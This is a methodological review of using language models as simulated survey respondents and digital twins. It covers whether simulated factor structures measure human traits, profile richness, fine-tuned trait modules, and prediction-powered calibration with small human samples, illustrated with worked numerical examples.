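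Findings about differences between people can still inform theories about individuals. Borsboom and Haslbeck point out that researchers learned that smoking causes cancer largely by comparing people. But we cannot infer a process in the members of a sample directly from a factor found in that sample. So even if a simulated sample had exactly the same factor loadings as a human sample, this would not show that the model arrives at its answers as people do.

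### The portrayed person and the model's estimate

If a profile describes a real employee, the simulated answers can be right or wrong about how engaged she is. The people in Song and Hong's study are invented, so they have no true level of engagement. Borsboom and colleagues argue that an estimate of someone's standing can be mistaken only if that person has a true standing. By that argument, a factor score for an invented team leader does not measure her engagement, even imprecisely.

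Even when the employees are real, a model that answers for them is more like an outside rater than a respondent. Suppose a personnel officer read 263 files and filled in the questionnaire for each employee. The officer might get many of them roughly right, but the officer's beliefs about which qualities go together would influence every questionnaire, and a factor analysis would partly recover those beliefs. Campbell and Fiske's data on schoolchildren had a similar problem, because classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty reflected the raters.

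The remaining interpretation is that the factor reflects the model's estimate of how people with the profile would answer. This fits the derivation best, because with separate prompts the factor is a function of the profile text. An item's loading is then how much the model's expected answer changes when the profile suggests a more engaged person. Equal loadings in the simulated and real samples would mean that, across items, the model's expected answers change with engagement in the same proportions as real people's answers do. That would be an impressive and useful result, but not evidence that engagement produced the simulated answers.

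A more direct test than comparing factor structures would be to group real people by profile, calculate each group's average engagement and correlate those averages with g(P). If the factor is a good estimate, the correlation should be high, even though the model cannot distinguish people with the same profile.

### Is it a mistake to give a model a human test?

Sühr and colleagues argue that interpreting a model's scores on human tests as measures of human traits is an "ontological error", a mistake about what kind of thing is being measured. They compare it to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died. They add that equal factor loadings for humans and models would not be enough to justify the interpretation, because human constructs summarise the behaviour of beings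 with bodies and social lives.

One could reply that a simulator only has to predict how a panel will answer, so a company that uses it for this need not care whether a model can be engaged. Similarly, nurses train on mannequins that have an artificial pulse but no heart, and these serve their purpose as long as the pulse behaves like a patient's.

The two arguments are mostly about different claims. The charge of an ontological error applies to anyone who concludes from a questionnaire that GPT-4 is open-minded, or that 500 simulated employees are engaged. It also applies to anyone who infers a shared construct from measurement invariance, since a perfect predictor of people's answers would pass every level of invariance testing without having the construct. Sühr and colleagues treat invariance as a necessary condition for comparing scores. Their position is compatible with the charge, because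 failing the test can refute the claim that models and people share a trait even though passing it cannot establish that claim.

Their argument does not apply to the claim that a panel will average 3.8 on an item. Whether that prediction is correct does not depend on what a language model is, and the only way to check it is to ask the panel. Defending simulated samples as predictions therefore answers anyone who dismisses them merely because models have no traits. But it does not make simulated scores measurements, because on the causal account of validity, a score measures engagement only if differences in engagement produced it.

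The reply also has a weakness. Borsboom and colleagues discuss a similar position, instrumentalism, which treats latent variables as mere tools for prediction or summarising data, and they cite the objection that it cannot explain why its predictions work. For a simulator, this matters most where no human answers exist yet. Suppose a model has predicted the loadings of 50 engagement items well, and a developer now wants to use it for items about grief. If the respondents were people, the developer could argue that a grieving person will recognise grief in the new items, but with a model the developer can only guess from its record on engagement how well it will predict the new loadings.

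## Can richer profiles, training or human calibration data close the gap?

Simulated answers usually vary too little and depend too much on a few details of the profile. Telling the model more about each person makes simulated respondents more varied but only slightly better at matching particular people. Training the model on people's answers can reproduce a factor structure when the researcher supplies the factors. Calibrating the estimates with a small human sample can remove the bias from an average or a coefficient, but it requires people's answers to the same question.

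### Personality scores, interviews and reasons

Stojanov (2026), in *Do participant-matched LLM personas approximate human survey data?*, had 177 people complete a questionnaire covering 91 psychological constructs. GPT-4o then answered as each of them, using a profile with either demographic details alone or demographic details plus the person's Big Five scores. Adding the Big Five scores made the simulated respondents vary much more, though still less than people. Average scores moved only slightly closer to the human ones, and the correlations between real and simulated scores rose modestly. Those correlations are a stricter test than the amount of variation, because any detail that differs between profiles can add variation, even an irrelevant one.

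*Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* reports that giving models interview transcripts brought their simulated answers closer to people's real ones. In the study, 19 staff members of after-school programmes gave interviews of 15 to 25 minutes and answered 15 items about why they exercise. Three models answered the same items with and without the transcripts. Adding demographic details to the transcripts made little further difference.

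The correlations between simulated and real answers ranged from .50 to .73, but they were at least .50 even when the prompt contained nothing about the person. Without information that distinguishes one staff member from another, the correlation can only reflect general patterns, such as that most people agree that exercise is valuable and few say they exercise because others tell them to. In every version, the simulated answers also varied much less than people's.

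Lim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators*, add a reason why someone with a trait might not answer as expected. An extravert who already has plenty of friends, for example, may disagree with "I like attending social events". The researchers told all 500 simulated respondents that they highly value the trait in question, and gave each a short life description containing one such reason. They then kept the new items whose simulated answers correlated best with answers to an established questionnaire. To check the selection, they had about 77 people answer each survey. The table shows how strongly the selected items correlated with the established scores among these people:

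| How the items were selected | Big Five | Schwartz's values | Character strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | .55 | .26 | .49 |
| Direct rating by a language model | .60 | .33 | .56 |
| Simulated respondents without reasons | .59 | .33 | .50 |
| With reasons the model invented freely | .63 | .31 | .59 |
| With real people's demographics instead | .52 | .30 | .53 |
| Established items, for comparison | .66 | .61 | .77 |

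Reasons helped on two of the three questionnaires. A more structured way of inventing reasons reached .35 on Schwartz's values, but choosing the best method for each questionnaire after seeing the results overstates the gain. The figures in the bottom row are probably also too high, because the established items contribute to the scores they are compared with. Demographics did worse than random selection on the Big Five.

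This use does not require a realistic sample. All the simulated respondents value the trait highly, and giving them different levels of it worked less well. The procedure is closer to a stress test of whether answers to an item still reflect the trait when something else about the person would push those answers in the opposite direction.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is a simulated respondent whose profile contains a lot of information from one real person. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* reports that twins built from interviews matched people's answers to the General Social Survey 85 per cent as accurately as those people matched their own answers two weeks later. The Twin-2K-500 project published 2,058 Americans' answers to about 500 questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives the accuracy of twins built from those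 answers as about .72, or .88 relative to people's own consistency.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested the Twin-2K-500 twins on new material. They invited the original participants to 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job, and had GPT-4.1 answer as each of the 1,784 people who took part. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale's range. The correlation shows, for each outcome, whether people with higher scores have twins with higher scores:

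| Profile | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers without a model | .629 | .00 |
| No profile | .734 | .08 |
| 14 demographic details | .746 | .15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | .748 | .20 |

Giving the twins hundreds of a person's earlier answers improved accuracy by only .002 over giving them demographics. It improved the correlation more, which is possible because correlation depends on whether the twins' answers vary with people's answers, not on how close they are. If two people answer 2 and 4 and both their twins answer 3, the average error is one point. If richer profiles lead the twins to answer 3 and 5, the average error is still one point, but the twins are now in the right order.

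The earlier accuracy of .72 was 88 per cent of people's own consistency, which implies a consistency of about .82. If people were equally consistent on the new outcomes, the random answers in the table would score 77 per cent by the same measure, and a model with no profile would score 90 per cent.

Correlations can mislead in the same way if researchers calculate them across questions for one person. Nearly everyone agrees more with "honesty matters" than with "crime pays", so the answers of a twin that always gives the average answer to each question will correlate well with almost anybody's. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated correlations both across questions and across people for newer models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. The correlations across questions were medium to large, but those across people were mostly below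 .30, and for about half of the tasks they were no higher than chance.

Peng and colleagues conclude that twins stay too close to the model's default. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers were on average .25 away from those of the real people, .18 from those the model gave without a profile, and .13 from those it gave with demographics only. Part of this pattern would appear even with excellent twins, because people's answers vary randomly and, at a consistency of .82, are .18 away from their own earlier answers. The spread of answers is clearer evidence, because the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Other models, including Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the dataset, did not do clearly better, and the highest average correlation was .23.

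*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly finds that many models had a low average error on personality questionnaires only because their answers stayed close to what is typical of the population or to their own default. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits.

### Which information helps

The relevance of the information in a profile seems to matter more than the amount. Zhang and Ma gave four models seven kinds of profile of the Twin-2K-500 participants and had them answer a 44-item Big Five questionnaire as those participants. Profiles made up of answers known to correlate with the Big Five worked nearly as well as profiles with everything available, and demographic profiles did clearly worse. Peng and colleagues found that a summary a tenth as long as the full profile performed about as well. *Structuring Survey Histories* describes the evidence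 on summaries as mixed, because an earlier summary for the same dataset did worse than the full transcript. The richest profiles include answers to other personality tests, so part of the task is predicting answers to one questionnaire from answers to similar ones, which a regression can also do.

Zhang and Ma also tested measurement invariance, using networks of items instead of a factor model. They link two items that still correlate after controlling for all the others, and clusters of linked items take the place of factors. An item's loading is the total strength of its links within its cluster. With the richest profiles, several models reproduced the five clusters found in people's answers. But in every comparison with people on this questionnaire, more than half of the items had significantly different loadings, compared with about one in 20 expected by chance. The loadings were often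 higher for the twins. On a second questionnaire, fewer than half of the items differed, perhaps partly because the sample was smaller (702).

Like Bai and colleagues, Zhang and Ma consider the ordinary invariance tests too hard for simulated data, because twins vary too little to match people's intercepts and residual variances. This argument holds for the residual variances, but lower variance need not change the intercepts. If every answer moved halfway towards the item's average, the loadings and intercepts would still be equal, the latent variance would be smaller, and only strict invariance would fail. A failure of scalar invariance would therefore still be informative.

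Simulated relations between constructs improve most when the model is given real answers for one of the constructs. In *LLM-Mirror*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the answers of 675 German bank customers on the bank's competence and likeability, on trust and on satisfaction, and asked it to predict their loyalty. The effect of satisfaction on loyalty was .32 in the simulated data and .22 among the customers, and the effect of trust was .53 and .40. When the model also had to generate the answers on trust and satisfaction, the effect of satisfaction rose to .71 and the effect of trust fell to .21. When the model was given only demographics, most effects in the study's two surveys did not resemble the human ones.

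Some errors do not come from missing information about the person, so a longer profile may not remove them. When Song and Hong added facts about people's use of digital devices, most of the missing low answers were still missing. Zhang and Ma tested anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards a number mentioned beforehand, by asking for the number of African countries. Twins run on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95 per cent of cases. Adding personal details to the profile does not remove the model's knowledge of that answer.

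### Training a model to follow trait scores

A written profile leaves the model to infer how strongly an answer should depend on a trait such as extraversion. Milano and Marocco train that dependence instead. They used a five-factor model to calculate five trait scores for each of 15,775 people from their answers to a 50-item Big Five questionnaire. They then froze a small open model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and trained only the small modules they added to it, which amount to about 0.4 per cent of its size. One module turns the five scores into eight artificial tokens placed before the item, and the others adjust the calculations in the model's last 12 layers.

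In training, the modules learned to predict each person's answers to 30 of the 50 items from the item's text and the five scores. To create new respondents, the researchers drew sets of five scores from a normal distribution with the same averages and covariances as people's scores. They then drew each simulated answer at random from the model's probabilities. They repeated the training five times and did the same with a larger model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

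The table gives the average Tucker's congruence with the human factors on the 20 items not used in training, and on a different 60-item questionnaire, the BFI-2. The first three rows and the prompts use Qwen or no language model at all:

| Method | 20 held-out items | BFI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen without trait scores | .28 | .23 |
| Small network using only sentence embeddings and trait scores | .40 | .28 |
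| Qwen with trait scores written in the prompt | .46 to .50 | .61 to .63 |
| Trained modules, Qwen | .85 | .81 |
| Trained modules, Llama | .87 | .80 |
| Two halves of the human sample | .99 | .98 |

Training clearly works better than prompting here, but the model tested is very small. A stronger model would probably make better use of a written profile, so the low scores for prompting do not show that it fails in general. The embedding network was trained on only 30 item texts, and its predictions for new items were barely better than guessing. That is weak evidence against the idea that item wording can produce the factors. Yanitski and Westbury partly recovered those factors from embeddings without such training.

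The trained model still loses some structure relative to the human ceiling. The short scales don't explain the loss, because two halves of the human sample reach .99 on the same 20 items. The model also reached .99 on the items it was trained on. Neuroticism was its weakest factor on new items, at about .75, compared with .98 between the two human halves.

The simulated respondents were also less consistent than real ones, the opposite of the fault in the Lithuanian audit. Their Cronbach's alpha on the held-out items averaged about .55, compared with .69 for people. Varying the temperature between 0.4 and 1.2 changed congruence by less than .05 on average.

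### What the researchers put in

The design is partly circular, as Milano and Marocco acknowledge. The trait scores come from a factor model of human answers, including answers to the 20 items later used for testing. The covariance of the five traits also comes from human data, so we would expect the simulated traits to correlate in the right directions. However, the sizes of these correlations differed from the human ones about three times as much as those in two halves of the human sample differed from each other. The researchers also used the held-out items to decide which version of each trained model to keep, though this cannot explain the result on the BFI-2.

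With five factors built in, the test on new items mainly measures whether the model can tell which score an item depends on and in which direction. That may be easy. Suppose a trait's four items load at .5, .6, .7 and .8 in people, and the other 16 items have loadings of .1 or −.1 on that factor. A program that gave the four items equal loadings and the others none would reach a congruence of .94 with the human loadings. Han and colleagues found that language models assign items to the right trait almost perfectly, so a useful baseline would be to let a model sort the new items and then generate answers with equal loadings. If this did as well as the trained modules, there would be little evidence that the modules had learned how strongly each item depends on its trait.

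### Grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination

Milano and Marocco therefore base their argument on measures not used in training. They gave 1,000 simulated respondents questionnaires on grit (persistence towards long-term goals), self-esteem, leadership and procrastination, and correlated each score with the five traits. They then compared each questionnaire's five correlations with those in published human research. The correlation between the simulated and human sets averaged .87 across the four questionnaires.

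This is less impressive when compared with a pattern that contains no information from the model. The researchers marked openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness as good and neuroticism as bad, and reversed all the signs for procrastination. This pattern reached .82. It did slightly better than the model on self-esteem and leadership, and worse on grit (.77 against .88) and procrastination (.63 against .73). People's own correlations have much the same shape, so the close result reflects the measure as much as the model.

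The researchers predicted each score from all five traits at once to remove what the traits share. Conscientiousness was the strongest predictor of grit in all ten trained models, and extraversion was the strongest predictor of leadership. Both results match the human literature. A single good-to-bad dimension cannot easily explain them, because it would tend to make the same trait the strongest predictor of both scores. The expected trait was the strongest predictor of procrastination in only six of the ten models and of self-esteem in only five, although several traits matter for self-esteem in people too.

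For grit, Milano and Marocco could also compare the simulation with 4,029 people who had answered the same items. Conscientiousness correlated .56 with grit among people and .54 in the simulation. Openness correlated .08 among people and .37 in the simulation, so some of the good-to-bad dimension remains. The five simulated correlations correlated .93 with the human ones, while the good-to-bad pattern would correlate .84 with them.

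This is good evidence that the trained model has more than one evaluative dimension. It is weaker evidence that the model represents traits, because all four outside measures are also questionnaires. Grit items about hard work and finishing tasks read much like conscientiousness items, so a model that encodes meaning would connect them. The researchers' prediction from wording alone reached only .35, but it used embeddings from the same small model, and embeddings distinguish opposites poorly. School grades or missed deadlines would make a better test.

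### Training on a small pilot

Few researchers have thousands of completed questionnaires to train on. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models on data from 74 people, 5 per cent of the participants in a South Korean survey about true and false COVID-19 claims. They then predicted how much more accurate each of the other 1,392 participants would rate the true claims than the false ones. The predictions correlated .37 with the real differences when the model had an added component that chose among the possible answers, and .17 without it.

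An untrained model reached .31 when asked about one claim at a time, compared with .12 when all 36 claims were in one prompt. Question format thus mattered more than the best training did. The trained model overstated how strongly people's characteristics predict their judgement by 28 per cent, and the one-at-a-time prompt overstated it by 48 per cent.

### Correcting an estimate with human answers

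Calibration does not try to make simulated respondents more lifelike. The researcher surveys a small random sample of people, has the model answer for the same people, and uses the difference to correct what the model gives for everyone else. The method is called prediction-powered inference. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) traces its logic to survey statistics of the 1980s and 1990s, which already combined random samples with predictions for the rest of a population. For an average, the version that Choi and colleagues use is:

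corrected average = human average + λ × (simulated average for the others − simulated average for the people surveyed)

The weight λ is the covariance between real and simulated answers, divided by the variance of the simulated answers. It is small when the model poorly predicts differences between people.

Suppose a company with 10,100 employees surveys 100 of them at random about an engagement item, and their answers average 3.40. The model's answers average 3.70 for the same 100 people and 3.80 for the other 10,000. The model is evidently about 0.3 too high. Subtracting that error from 3.80 gives a corrected average of 3.50 if λ is 1.

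But if the model can barely predict who is more engaged, the difference of 0.10 between its two averages should get less weight. Suppose the real answers have a standard deviation of 1, the simulated ones 0.5, and the correlation between them is .20, the average Peng and colleagues found for digital twins. Then λ is .20 × 1 / 0.5 = 0.4, and the corrected average is 3.40 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 3.44.

The 95 per cent margin of error is 0.196 for the 100 people alone and 0.192 after the correction. With λ fixed at 1 it would be 0.201, so the company would get a more precise estimate from the 100 people alone.

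With a very large simulated sample and the best λ, the margin of error is multiplied by √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between real and simulated answers. A hundred people then give the same precision as up to 100 / (1 − r²) people without a model. That is 104 people for a correlation of .20, 133 for .50 and 278 for .80. The weak correlations of today's digital twins therefore limit calibration too. *This human study did not involve human subjects* also warns that the gains may be modest, because people's behaviour varies so much.

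*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies the idea to experiments and other studies. It treats human responses as the gold standard and the model's predictions as observations that may or may not be informative. To estimate the effect of a training programme, for instance, a researcher can correct the averages for the trained and control groups, then subtract the control average from the trained one. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) provides software for randomised experiments of this kind.

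Regression coefficients can be corrected in the same way. If performance rises with each unit of engagement by 0.40 among the people surveyed, by 0.70 in the simulated answers for those people and by 0.72 in the large simulated sample, the corrected coefficient with λ = 1 is 0.72 + (0.40 − 0.70) = 0.42. As *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) explains, the corrected coefficient estimates the same quantity as one calculated from human data alone. This is a firmer basis for using simulated answers than showing that a model did well on some tasks and hoping it will do well on related ones.

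The correction is right on average over many samples, but it can make a particular estimate worse. In the COVID-19 survey, the true average rating of the false claims was 2.04. The correction improved the estimate from a prompt with all the claims at once, moving it from 1.77 to 2.12, but worsened another prompt's estimate, moving it from 2.02 to 2.11. The corrected estimates for all four prompts fell between 2.11 and 2.12, which suggests that they mostly reflected the 74 people, whose average was probably a little high.

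The human answers used for the correction must also be new to the model. If the model memorised the 74 people's answers during training, it will appear to make no errors on them, and the correction will be zero. The people surveyed must be a random sample of the population, or the estimate will share the sample's bias.

### What calibration leaves alone

Correcting an item's average does not correct its correlations, its spread or anyone's individual answer. Zhang and Ma used part of their human sample to estimate how far the twins' answers to each item were too high or too low on average, then removed that error from the twins' answers for everyone else. The differences in average trait scores almost disappeared, but the correlations between real and simulated answers hardly changed. Reshaping the twins' answers to match the human distribution lowered those correlations.

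A fuller correction also adjusted how much weight the twins' answers received. It brought the relations between personality and other scales closer to those in the human answers. It worked most reliably when a quarter or half of the participants supplied human data, which removes much of the saving from using twins.

Calibration also does not show what a score measures. In the company example, salary or length of service could replace the simulated answers, and the correction would work just as well if the replacement correlated as strongly with the real answers. So a successful correction is not evidence that the simulated answers reflect engagement. The corrected average measures whatever people's real answers measure. If the item picks up good mood as well as engagement, the corrected average does too, however precise it is.

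Someone developing a new scale gains the least from this method. The correction requires people's answers to the same items, so a developer who wants to know how people will respond to new items about grief has to give those items to some people first.
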